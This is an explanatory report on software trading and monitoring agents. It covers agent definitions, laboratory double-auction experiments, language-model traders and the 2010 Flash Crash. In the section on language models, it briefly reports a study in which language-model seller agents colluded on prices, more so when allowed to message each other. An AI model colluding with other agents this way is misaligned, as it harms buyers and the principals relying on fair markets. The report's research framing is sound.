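# Autonomous software agents in electronic trading and environmental monitoring

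## What a software agent is and what people hand over to it

A software agent is a computer program that senses its surroundings and acts on them for a person or organisation, called its principal, without the principal's approval of each act. A pension fund that has to sell a large block of shares can give the job to a trading agent, a program that chooses and sends orders or offers in a market. The agent picks the moment, size and price of many small orders over the day. The Dutch authorities leave it to a computer to close the Maeslant Barrier, a storm surge barrier near Rotterdam. That computer is a monitoring agent, which watches a physical or technical system and orders remedial action, meaning a step that prevents or limits harm.

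### Two definitions and a thermostat

Computer scientists have never agreed on what makes a program an agent. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), a survey of the then-young field, identified four properties that most researchers in it could accept. Autonomy means that the program runs without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state. Social ability means that it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people, in a shared language. Reactivity means that it perceives its environment and responds to changes in time. Pro-activity means that it also takes the initiative towards a goal.

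The share-selling program fairly clearly has all four. Nobody approves its individual orders, it deals with other traders' programs through the market's message format, it slows down when buyers disappear, and it keeps trying to sell every share by the close. Some researchers require more of an agent and describe agents in terms of belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings called this the stronger and more contentious notion of agency.

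A year later, Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, tried to distinguish agents from ordinary software. They define an autonomous agent as a part of an environment that senses and acts on that environment over time, follows its own agenda, and affects through its actions what it will sense later. A payroll program is not an agent because its output does not normally affect its next input, and because it runs once and then sits idle until somebody calls it again. A spell checker that a writer starts by hand is typically not an agent either, but one that monitors typing and corrects errors as they occur might well be.

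Definitions of an agent differ on whether a thermostat qualifies. *Intelligent Agents*, a later textbook chapter by Wooldridge, describes a thermostat as a sensor with two rules, which turn the heating on if the room is too cold and off if the temperature is OK. Even this simple device can fail at its task, since the heater may not warm the room if the door is open. Wooldridge is willing to view any control system as an agent, including nuclear reactor controls, and requires reactivity, pro-activity and social ability only of what he calls intelligent agents. Franklin and Graesser also include the thermostat, as the lowest case their definition admits. An ordinary thermostat doesn't meet the four criteria of 1995, if only because it exchanges no messages with others.

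One objection to calling software an agent is that the word may explain nothing. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which one can consistently describe as a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes that people want light. This description isn't useful, because everybody knows a simpler one. *Agents and Devices* (2018) compares how simple such rival descriptions are. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newtonian physics than from a wish to reach the ground. For the network inside AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its numerical weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

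Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a different test, which is to change what the system's actions do and see whether its behaviour changes too. Suppose an engineer alters the heater so that it cools. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. An agent would adapt, by their definition, so the thermostat is not an agent. But designers who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as one. This seems the most useful result in this literature for anyone investigating an accident, because when a simple device pursues the wrong goal, the explanation probably lies with the people who specified it.

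*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) takes a stricter view, reserving agency for systems that deliberate with a model of the world, so a thermostat is an agent only metaphorically. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues doubt that we can say whether a system is an agent before we decide where its boundary lies, which causes to consider, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. Without a standard for meaningful goals, for example, even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could be credited with the goal of 20 degrees.

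If Abel and colleagues are right, it makes sense to choose a definition that suits the purpose. This report examines how harm came about and who answers for it, so the absence of human approval matters much more than whether the system deliberated. Simple systems therefore count as agents here whenever they act unasked, and a two-line rule that can disconnect a power station deserves more attention than a sophisticated program that sorts mail.

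### What delegation transfers

Franklin and Graesser noticed that people use "agent" to mean either one who acts or one who acts in place of another with permission. They defined the first sense. Trading and monitoring agents fit both, and the second involves a principal, the party the agent acts for. Balke and Eymann (2008), approaching the subject from law in *The Conclusion of Contracts by Software Agents*, added a layer for the principal above the usual textbook diagram of a program and its environment, with arrows for sensing and acting. The principal has a separate view of the world, derives objectives from it and gives these to the program. The two views can differ. For example, a fund manager may know that a company's results are due at noon, while the agent selling the shares receives only prices and volumes.

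A principal who delegates a task to an agent also hands over the authority and resources to carry it out. Fasli stresses in *On agent technology for e-commerce* (2007) that the principal loses control over how the agent does the task but remains accountable for the outcome. Principals can limit this loss of control because autonomy is adjustable, as Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) put it in their lecture slides, and a designer can have an agent pass some decisions up to a higher authority. This takes time, however, and speed is often why the principal wanted an agent.

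*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes the principal, who holds the mandate and can revoke it, from the owner, who keeps the agent running and can shut it down. These may be different parties, as when a customer holds the mandate and a software vendor runs the program. If the customer revokes the mandate, the agent loses its authority to act, but it can still send orders while the vendor's server is running.

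### The order book

A trading agent mainly senses an order book, a market's list of waiting buy and sell orders sorted by price. According to *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015), more than half of the world's financial markets use one. The bid is the highest price a waiting buyer offers, and the ask is the lowest price a waiting seller will accept. The spread is the gap between them, and the depth is the volume waiting at each price. When two orders have the same price, most exchanges give priority to the earlier one.

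Traders add to this list or take from it with two main types of order, which the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes in *Types of Orders*. A market order is an order to buy or sell immediately; the trader can count on a trade but not on its price. A limit order is an order to buy or sell only at a set price or a better one, so the trade may never happen.

Take a small book for one company's shares:

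| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.10 | 500 |
| Sell | $10.03 | 200 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 100 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 300 |

Suppose the bid is $10.00 and the ask is $10.02, so the spread is two cents. An agent sends a limit order to buy 200 shares at $10.02. It gets 100 at once, and the other 100 join the book as the new best bid. The best ask is now $10.03, so the spread shrinks to one cent.

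Suppose the agent had instead sent a market order for 400 shares to the original book. It would have bought 100 at $10.02, 200 at $10.03 and the last 100 at $10.10, for a total of $4,018, or about $10.05 a share. The ask would then stand at $10.10 and the spread at ten cents, even though there had been no news about the company. Every other program watching this book would detect a sharp rise. One agent's order is part of the next agent's surroundings, and if the second agent reacts by buying as well, a third may react to that, in a chain of reactions called a cascade.

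Traders may also withdraw a waiting order at any time before it trades, as *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) notes. The displayed depth is therefore not guaranteed. A seller who shows 500 shares at $10.10 can cancel that order before a buyer's order arrives.

### Trading agents by task

An execution agent carries out a large order for an investor who has already decided to buy or sell. The investor sets the quantity and usually a deadline. The agent splits the order into small pieces and spreads them out, because a single large market order would fill at worse and worse prices, as in the example.

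Market-making agents keep a buy order and a sell order in the book at the same time, rather than working through a set quantity, and earn the spread when both orders trade. In the example book above, a market maker who buys at $10.00 and sells at $10.02 earns two cents a share. The danger is that the price falls and leaves the agent holding shares it bought on the way down. It usually responds by widening the spread or withdrawing its orders, which protects its principal but leaves other traders with a thinner book.

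Arbitrage agents look for the same asset at different prices on different exchanges. If one exchange has a share on offer at $10.02 while another has a bid of $10.05, the agent buys on the first and sells on the second. It has to act before its rivals do, and having a person check each trade would make it too slow. Arbitrage also links prices across markets, so a price shock on one exchange can reach the other within moments.

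In an auction, the principal typically gives a bidding agent a reservation price, the most it may pay, and lets the agent decide when and how much to bid. Fasli points out that a seller's agent that learns this price can raise its counteroffers to match it, and that anyone who can alter the price can make the bidding agent overpay. Researchers have also tested agents in harder settings, such as the Trading Agent Competition, where programs run competing supply chains under uncertainty.

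Shopping agents search for goods and compare offers for a buyer, and pricing agents set and adjust a seller's prices, often in response to competitors. According to Fasli, early shopping agents such as BargainFinder and Shopbot fell short of expectations. She would not call the comparison sites of 2007 agents in the strict sense, because vendors supplied the catalogues and paid for their listings. Shoppers might well have mistaken these vendor-funded sites for their own agents.

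### Monitoring agents by what they may do

The important difference among programs that monitor a physical or technical system is how much authority their principals give them. Some may only report. Wooldridge's example is xbiff, which checks a user's incoming mail and changes an icon when there are unread messages. Others may recommend an action. For example, a program might tell an operator that a pump is overheating and propose stopping it, but the operator decides. Programs with the most authority put the remedy into effect themselves, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on or off and a grid protection system does when it disconnects a generator.

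A program that only recommends actions can, in practice, end up making the decisions. An operator with an hour to consider a proposal can judge it, but one with ten seconds and no independent reading to check against the program's will usually approve it. An investigator therefore needs to know how much time and information the operator had, as well as who was formally responsible for the decision.

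A monitoring agent can fail to act when it should, or act when it should not. A more sensitive trigger makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. Designers can tolerate many false positives if the agent only raises an alarm. But if its response itself does damage, for example by cutting off electricity, they have to weigh the two errors against each other in advance and set the trigger's threshold accordingly.

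### Agents built on language models

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, so that it can answer questions, follow instructions and write computer code. Developers make a language-model agent by connecting the model to other software. This software sends the model messages and data, carries out the actions it requests, such as a search or a purchase, and returns the results so that the model can choose the next step.

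Current language-model agents can revise a plan and continue until they judge the task complete. But Ferreira observes that most of them start only in response to an outside trigger, typically a user's request or a schedule. In that respect a thermostat is more independent, because it is always on and needs no instruction to act. Once started, though, a language-model agent has much more freedom, and its principal cannot predict what it will do, as one can with a thermostat from its two rules about the heater.

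### Three questions for every case

A simple agent decides by applying a rule to a reading. After a bad decision, investigators can check whether the rule was wrong, the reading was wrong, or both were right but nobody had foreseen the circumstances. The decisions of a program that learned its behaviour, or that runs on a language model, are harder to explain afterwards, and investigators may have to rely on records of its inputs and outputs.

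The parties who may be held responsible for what an agent does include its principal, its owner, the people who designed or tested the program, and the operator of the market or network in which it acts. A regulator may fine one of them while a court holds another to a contract, and sometimes nobody pays. Some philosophers think that no person can fairly be held responsible for what certain machines do, and they call this the responsibility gap.

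The last question is what could have stopped it. A check might have rejected the order before it reached the market, or a person might have had a switch and the authority to use it. The answer depends on whether each control existed, covered this act, and could work as fast as the agent.

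## Trading against people: the laboratory market experiments

On a real exchange, nobody can measure how close a trading agent came to the best possible result, because nobody knows what each share is worth to each trader. In the laboratory, economists set those values themselves. Vernon Smith, then at Purdue University, introduced this method in experiments published in 1962, and later studies of people trading against programs have mostly kept his design.

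### The continuous double auction

In a continuous double auction, buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce asks at any time, and a trade happens whenever someone accepts a price from the other side. Unlike an art sale, where only buyers quote prices, it has no auctioneer. The order book is the electronic form of this auction.

Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 University of Bristol review for the UK government, describes how Smith ran his markets. He gave each participant a secret limit price, the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller should accept. Participants earned the difference between their limit and the price they traded at. After five to ten minutes he ended the trading "day", handed out fresh money and goods, and started again.

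Take a market with four traders, each of whom can trade one unit:

| Trader | Role | Limit price |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Buyer | $10 |
| Ben | Buyer | $7 |
| Cara | Seller | $4 |
| Dan | Seller | $8 |

If Ana buys from Cara, the two of them gain $6 in total, and the price only determines how they split it. Ben and Dan then can't agree on a price, so $6 is the most this market can yield. If Ben reaches Cara first, he and Cara gain $3 and Ana has to buy from Dan for a gain of $2. The total is then $5, even though there were two trades instead of one. Allocative efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders realise, in this case five sixths, or 83%.

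A price between $7 and $8 would have prevented the loss, because Ben would not have bought and Dan would not have sold. Economists call this the equilibrium price, at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers offer. None of Smith's participants had enough information to calculate it, but prices moved towards it over a few days of trading, and efficiency typically came very close to 100% after one or two days.

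### Traders that bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993) tested how much of this success was due to the traders by replacing them with "zero-intelligence" programs, which have no memory, learn nothing and don't try to make a profit. The simplest version draws each bid or ask at random between zero and a fixed maximum, and trades whenever a bid and an ask cross. Its prices looked like noise. A second version also draws at random, but its buyers never bid above their limits and its sellers never ask for less than theirs. This constraint alone brought efficiency close to 100%.

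In the four-trader market, for example, Ben's program never bids more than $7 and Dan's never asks for less than $8, so these two can't trade with each other. If Ana's and Cara's programs trade first, the total is $6. Any other order ends with two trades and a total of $5, so given enough time, random bidding scores at least 83% here. Without the constraint, Ben's program could still buy from Dan's at a loss after Ana's and Cara's had traded, which would reduce the total to $5.

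Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency derives largely from the structure of the auction, whatever the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning. This seems only partly right, because an exchange has no information about what a share is worth to a particular buyer and so can't reject a bid for exceeding that value. The no-loss constraint is part of the trading program, and a program with the wrong limit price can lose money even in a perfectly designed market. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* repeated the simulations and found that the result also depends on an unnoticed assumption about the market's protocol.

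High efficiency doesn't guarantee a sensible price either. Dave Cliff, later a Foresight co-author, showed in 1997 that random traders approach the equilibrium price only under certain patterns of supply and demand. If five buyers each value a unit at $10 and three sellers each have one unit and won't accept less than $4, two buyers must go without. Competition should push the price up to $10, but the random programs would keep trading anywhere between $4 and $10. Efficiency wouldn't suffer in this market, because every sale yields a total gain of $6 at any price, although Foresight infers that it would suffer wherever random traders miss the equilibrium. The sellers would earn much less than they could, and a test that measured only total gains would miss this.

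### ZIP: a margin that adapts

Cliff's alternative was a program called ZIP, for zero-intelligence-plus. Each ZIP trader has a private profit margin. With a limit of $2.00 and a margin of 10%, a ZIP seller asks $2.20 and a ZIP buyer bids $1.80.

ZIP adjusts the margin after each quote in the market, depending on the price and on whether anyone accepted it. If a trade shows that the program could have obtained a better price than its own quote, it raises its margin. If the program still has a unit to trade and the latest quote suggests that its own price is uncompetitive, it lowers its margin. The size of the step follows from a simple formula:

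new quote = old quote + β × (target − old quote)

Here β is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, and the target is the latest market price plus or minus a small random amount. The new margin is the gap between the new quote and the limit price, divided by the limit price. Cliff's full version also smooths the steps, so one odd price doesn't change the margin too much.

Suppose that ZIP programs trade for Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan with β at 0.3, and that Ana's program accepts an ask of $6.00 from Cara's. Without the random amount and the smoothing, the quotes change as follows:

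| Program | Old quote | New quote | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's (buyer) | $8.00 | $7.40 | It was ready to pay more than $6.00 |
| Ben's (buyer) | $5.60 | $5.72 | It missed a unit that sold for $6.00 |
| Cara's (seller) | $6.00 | $6.00 | It sold at its own price |
| Dan's (seller) | $9.00 | $9.00 | A sale at a lower ask doesn't prove that $9.00 is too high |

For Ana's program, the calculation is 8.00 + 0.3 × (6.00 − 8.00) = 7.40, which raises its margin from 20% to 26%. The price of $6.00 is below the equilibrium range. Ben's program now pushes it up by bidding more, and Cara's does so by asking a few cents more the next day because of the random amount.

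In Cliff's simulations, ZIP traders reached the equilibrium price in markets where random bidders had failed to, and they adjusted when supply or demand shifted. He had meant to show how little intelligence a trader needs to produce human-like prices, not to build a program that could beat people.

### The IBM experiment

In *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (2001), Das, Hanson, Kephart and Tesauro of IBM put people and agents into the same continuous double auction for the first time. They ran six sessions, each with equal numbers of people and agents. The agents used ZIP in two sessions and a modified version of an algorithm by Steve Gjerstad and John Dickhaut in the other four. The Gjerstad-Dickhaut algorithm estimates from recent trading how likely someone is to accept each possible price, multiplies this probability by the profit, and quotes the price with the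 highest expected profit. For example, a seller with a limit of $4 might have a 90% chance of selling at $6 and a 40% chance at $8. The expected profits are $1.80 and $1.60, so the seller asks $6.

The experimenters slowed the agents down so that people had a reasonable chance of trading with them. A fast agent slept for about one second at a time but woke early for any new quote or trade. A slow one slept for about five seconds and woke early only for trades. Five of the six sessions used fast agents.

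The agents did better than the people in every session. According to Foresight, their average surplus, or total profit, was 10,381, against 7,358 for the people. This 41% lead probably overstates the agents' skill, because the limit prices seem to have favoured them. A fairer comparison allows for this by measuring each group's surplus against what it would have earned at the equilibrium price. On that measure the agents scored 102.6% and the people 87.6%, a lead of 17%. A group can score above 100% by trading at better prices than the equilibrium, at the other group's expense.

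These averages also imply that most of what the people lost was gains from trade that the mixed market failed to realise. The agents earned roughly 260 more than they would have at the equilibrium price, while the people earned about 1,040 less. Prices stayed far from equilibrium, which surprised Das and his colleagues because markets of only people or only agents had converged reliably.

Foresight attributes the agents' lead mainly to speed. An agent that reacts within a second can take a good price before a person has finished reading it. But the agents also won the only session with slow ZIP traders, which is weak evidence that speed doesn't explain everything. The artificial design may also have helped the agents. All traders received their orders at the start of each period, which probably caused an opening rush that favoured quick traders.

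### What later experiments changed

Nobody published a replication for ten years. De Luca and Cliff then tested newer algorithms in the IBM set-up in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions* (2011), and agents again beat people. A strategy called Adaptive Aggressive, loosely based on ZIP, did best.

For the Foresight review, the Bristol group then released the orders gradually, as they arrive in real markets, and the agents no longer clearly outperformed people. Gradual release may not be the only reason, because the group's software let people manage several orders at once but gave each agent only one at a time. Slowing the agents to human speed also changed how the market behaved, but there were too few sessions to tell how reliable this effect was.

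For *Speed Traps* (2020), Peng, Shachat and colleagues ran a much larger test with 746 students in Wuhan. Some of their markets resembled IBM's, with three people and three ZIP agents on each side. Fast agents, which acted about once a second, took 49.96% of the possible surplus, about one percentage point more than the 48.97% that people took. The fast agents did better than people as buyers but worse as sellers. Slow agents, which acted about every five seconds, took 47.34%, and people took 51.05%.

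In other sessions, Peng and colleagues put all the agents on one side of the market and all the people on the other. People generally outperformed the fast agents, which did worst in markets with only one or two sellers. In the published version of the study, Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2024) describe a "speed trap" in which fast agents captured minimal surplus. Some cases came close to first-degree price discrimination, where each buyer pays the most it is willing to pay.

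ZIP's update rule may explain this result. A ZIP buyer that hasn't traded raises its bid when it sees rival bids fail, and fast agents give one another many such signals in a short time. They can compete away their own profit while a person waits. Slow agents follow the same rule but did about as well as people in these markets, and sometimes better. IBM's result therefore holds only for particular combinations of algorithm, speed and market, and a principal who buys a faster agent may well get a worse price.

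### Language models in the same market

Anyone can inspect ZIP's trading rule, but a language model receives instructions in words, and its trading behaviour has to be found by experiment. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated Smith's 1962 design with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all running on the same model, with an equilibrium of six trades at $2.00. Each trader received its own limit price, the current best quotes, the trading history and instructions to maximise profit. The software picked a trader at random for each turn. A run had five rounds of up to 300 turns each, and each model completed ten runs.

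Price dispersion in the table is the typical distance of trade prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. The first figure in each cell is for round one and the second for round five.

| Traders | Price dispersion | Allocative efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 11.8 → 3.5 | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 → 11.7 | 79% → 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 → 28.1 | 83% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 → 15.6 | 47% → 67% |

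None of the models fully converged on the equilibrium, and the smallest came closest. GPT-5.4 averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades a round instead of six. Its agents typically improved the best quote by one cent and waited for the gap between bid and ask to close, which takes about 50 quotes when the gap is 50 cents. Struski and colleagues concede that longer rounds might produce more trades, but argue that slow convergence is itself a problem. Gode and Sunder's random bidders came close to full efficiency, though under different time limits and rules. The figures therefore aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a sophisticated trader can miss gains that a random one would capture.

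Another weakness of GPT-5.4 was that its agents opened at exactly their own limit price in all but one of the cases where the other side had quoted first. They gave up their whole profit in the first offer and revealed the number a principal most needs to keep secret.

Language models have also produced high prices in such markets. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues had them play both buyers and sellers of heavy metals. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and sooner when they were under pressure to make more profit. Struski and colleagues warn that high prices and one-cent undercutting don't prove collusion, because models that aren't colluding may also miss the equilibrium. This is a good objection to judging from prices alone, but it is weaker against the finding about messages, which comes from comparing sellers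 who could message each other with sellers who couldn't.

Another experiment used a market for a financial asset with a known fundamental value. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), by Henning, Ojha and colleagues, compared markets of 20 copies of one model with 19 markets of people and found that the models did not trade as people do. But the people and the models were in separate markets, and the two double-auction studies had no human traders, so none of these studies can show whether a language model, like IBM's agents, would earn more than the people it trades against.

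### People who don't know they face a program

Electronic exchanges generally conceal who placed an order, so a person can't tell whether the other party is a program. This does limited harm in the laboratory. Participants know exactly what a unit is worth to them and can refuse a bad price, so even those who earned less than the agents still profited from trading. An investor in shares is less protected, because the shares' value is uncertain and a program may already have reacted to news that the investor hasn't seen.

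Agents can also benefit the market as a whole by making prices more accurate, while costing individual traders money. Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2022) found that arbitrage robots reduced mispricing in an experimental asset market, but that the robots' gains reduced people's earnings. The traders who lose money may not be the ones who benefit from more accurate prices.

People's ignorance of the agents' presence is a better reason to call the agents' advantage unfair than speed is. People differ in speed too, and Peng and colleagues found that those with quicker reactions earned more. But people who know about the agents can use that information. Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt tested the effect of this knowledge in 18 sessions, which Foresight describes. Six had only people, six added simple arbitrage agents without telling the participants, and six added the agents and told them.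 The market was less efficient with undisclosed agents than with people alone. It was more efficient when people knew about the agents. Grossklags and Schmidt cautioned that results varied a lot between sessions.

Peng and colleagues told all their participants that programs might be present, so the small gap they found may not apply to people who suspect nothing. Participants' judgements about whether programs were active depended strongly on their scores in a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers, so leaving people to work this out for themselves would favour some over others.

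Telling traders that programs operate in a market costs almost nothing, and the limited evidence suggests that it helps. Labelling each order is harder to justify. A seller who knew that the buyers were fast ZIP agents might get a higher price just by waiting for them to raise their bids, and the buyer paying that price could be a pension fund acting for people with no more expertise than the seller.

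## Many trading programs at once: the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

A laboratory market has a few dozen traders and no links to other markets, whereas US shares and share futures trade in many connected markets, where thousands of trading agents react to one another's orders. In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly.

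The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash together. They published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), but the commissioners expressed no view on it. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints the report's summary, which describes the afternoon's events in New York time, in places second by second.

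### A sale tied to volume

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. The E-mini trades only on an exchange run by CME Group in Chicago, and broad price moves usually appear there before they appear in the prices of individual shares.

Traders had been nervous about Greek government debt since the morning. By 2:30 p.m., waiting buy orders in the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further losses. The staffs didn't name the company. According to MarketWatch, many people blamed Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets.

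The company used an execution agent that sold at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. For an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual orders with agents that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

A rule that ties the pace of selling to trading volume is sensible in a normal market, where heavy trading usually means that there are many buyers and that a small share of the sales will go unnoticed. But volume can also be high when few buyers want to keep what they buy, because it only measures how often contracts change hands.

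### How resales speed up the seller

Suppose an agent sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, and all other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves. In the first minute the agent sells 900. If investors who want to keep the contracts buy them all, volume rises to 10,900, and the agent sells 981 in the second minute.

Now suppose that fast traders buy the 900 contracts first, and that each contract changes hands five more times before it reaches an investor who keeps it. Each contract then produces six trades instead of one. Volume in the first minute is 10,000 + 6 × 900 = 15,400, so the agent sells 1,386 contracts in the second minute. The table shows its sales for different numbers of resales:

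| Resales per contract | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 989 |
| 5 | 900 | 1,386 | 1,648 | 1,790 | 1,867 |
| 14 | 900 | 2,115 | 3,755 | 5,970 | 8,959 |

If r is the number of resales, the rule for each minute is:

volume = 10,000 + 0.09 × (1 + r) × previous minute's volume

When 0.09 × (1 + r) is below 1, the agent's selling rate levels off. With five resales (r = 5), it settles at about 1,957 contracts a minute. Above roughly ten resales, the product exceeds 1 and the agent keeps selling faster until it has nothing left to sell, even if investors want no more contracts than before.

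These numbers are invented, but the economist Albert Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, describes the same mechanism on 6 May. In his view, a burst of trading among fast traders made the program following the 9% rule sell faster and probably increased the sale's temporary effect on prices.

### From 2:41 to the five-second pause

High-frequency traders run agents that trade large numbers of contracts but hold few at any moment. They were probably among the first buyers of the fund's contracts, and they built up a net holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total, over a third of the volume. The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes. Arbitrage agents bought the cheaper futures and sold shares and SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. SPY also fell about 3%.

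The staffs saw a "hot-potato" effect from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, when high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. Waiting buy orders were down to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The price dropped another 1.7% in these 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28, an automatic control called Stop Logic paused trading at the futures exchange. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that it guards against cascades of stop orders, instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. If a cascade would move the E-mini's price more than six index points, the exchange stops matching orders for five seconds. Traders can still add, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the price at which trading resumes.

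Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the E-mini soon began to recover. The staffs credited the pause with giving people and programs time to reassess. That is plausible, though buyers may also have returned because the price had fallen so far. There is no way to test what would have happened without the pause.

The fund's agent sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes afterwards, finishing at about 2:51. Prices rose during this second period even though the agent was selling more than twice as fast, so its speed alone can't explain the crash. The number of buyers willing to take the contracts must have mattered at least as much.

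### Shares for a cent

The trouble in individual shares got worse after the futures started to recover. Many firms had programmed their market-making agents to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was going on. They had to work out whether the data were wrong, how much their firm had already lost, and whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave it with unwanted shares. Some firms widened their spreads, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others traded by hand but could follow only some of their shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

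Each firm had a good reason to stop trading, but so many stopped at once that hardly any buyers remained. Protective disconnections in a power grid can add up in the same way.

Market orders to sell then met stub quotes, which are placeholder orders at absurd prices. Market makers kept these quotes in the book because the rules required them always to offer both a buying and a selling price. Some shares traded at a cent or less and others at $100,000. According to a CME Group incident report, Accenture, a large consulting company, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after E-mini trading had resumed. The New York Stock Exchange had triggered its own slowdown for Accenture and other shares, but orders went to other exchanges, which may have had fewer buyers.

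Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 price, many of them for private investors. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the close, but did not cancel sales at half the 2:40 price.

### The dispute over causes

The SEC and CFTC staffs concluded that, in a stressed market, the automated execution of one large order can trigger extreme price moves, especially if the agent ignores price. The best evidence is their count of trades by investors who were building up or reducing positions rather than trading in and out. From 2:32 to 2:45, the sellers in this group sold over 80,000 contracts net, while the buyers bought about 50,000. Without the fund's 35,000 contracts, selling and buying would have been nearly balanced. This assumes that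 everyone else would have traded the same way, which is doubtful, but the comparison still suggests that the sale was more than a minor factor.

CME Group (2010) replied to the report the day after its date. It called the fund's orders legitimate and pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume. It added that the fund sold more than half of them while the market was rising and accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. As the operator of the market, CME Group had an interest in this conclusion, but the figures fit the staffs' timeline.

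The 1.3% comparison is weak because the day's volume counts the same contract again each time a trader passes it on. The 5% figure is stronger evidence, since it shows that other traders did most of the selling when prices fell fastest. But it doesn't rule out the feedback. In the last row of the example, the agent's sales are always less than 7% of the volume in the same minute, because the agent bases them on the previous minute's volume while volume is still growing. Sources also disagree about how aggressively the agent sold. Kirilenko and colleagues cite the data company Nanex, which argued that the agent never sent orders designed to trade immediately, and a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, which found that half of the agent's orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

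Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with codes for more than 15,000 accounts. They classified 16 of these accounts as high-frequency traders, based on how they had traded before the crash. This group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so it could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The high-frequency traders did not significantly change how they traded while prices fell, but slower market makers did.

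The 16 accounts also often took the last waiting orders at a price just before it moved on normal days. They accounted for about 34% of the selling that traded immediately against waiting bids, but for 55% of it just before a price drop. The study's findings therefore make it unlikely that a malfunction or a sudden change of strategy by the fast traders caused the crash. The fast traders may still have made it worse, because an ordinary strategy can deepen a fall when there are few other buyers. The study also doesn't independently confirm the staffs' account, which drew partly on an early version of it.

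Kirilenko and colleagues could see only orders that traded. This matters because US regulators accused Navinder Sarao, a trader from west London, of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade. British police arrested Sarao in April 2015. His case was the first in which US regulators alleged that manipulation played a role in the crash (Fortune, 2015).

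Sarao's trading agent was a modified version of a standard trading platform. According to CFTC (2015), it placed four to six very large sell orders in the E-mini book, at least three or four price levels above the best ask. The agent moved these orders when the price moved, so that other traders could see them but hardly ever trade with them. The orders gave the impression of heavy selling to come, and Sarao could profit from the resulting price moves.

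In 2016 Sarao admitted the regulator's allegations and agreed to a court order, summarised in the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). He had run the program for almost four and a half hours on 6 May 2010. It changed its orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth roughly $170–200 million and made up 20–29% of all waiting sell orders. The court found that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book, which had contributed to the loss of buyers.

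This establishes that Sarao manipulated the market that day, but the crash might still have happened without him. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40, a minute before the steep fall began, so the orders could only have contributed by discouraging buyers beforehand. The regulator says he used the program on more than 400 trading days, so it wasn't enough to cause a crash by itself. Most likely, the fund's sale set off the fall in a market that was already short of buyers, partly because of Sarao, and the fast traders' resales and the other firms' withdrawals then made it much worse.

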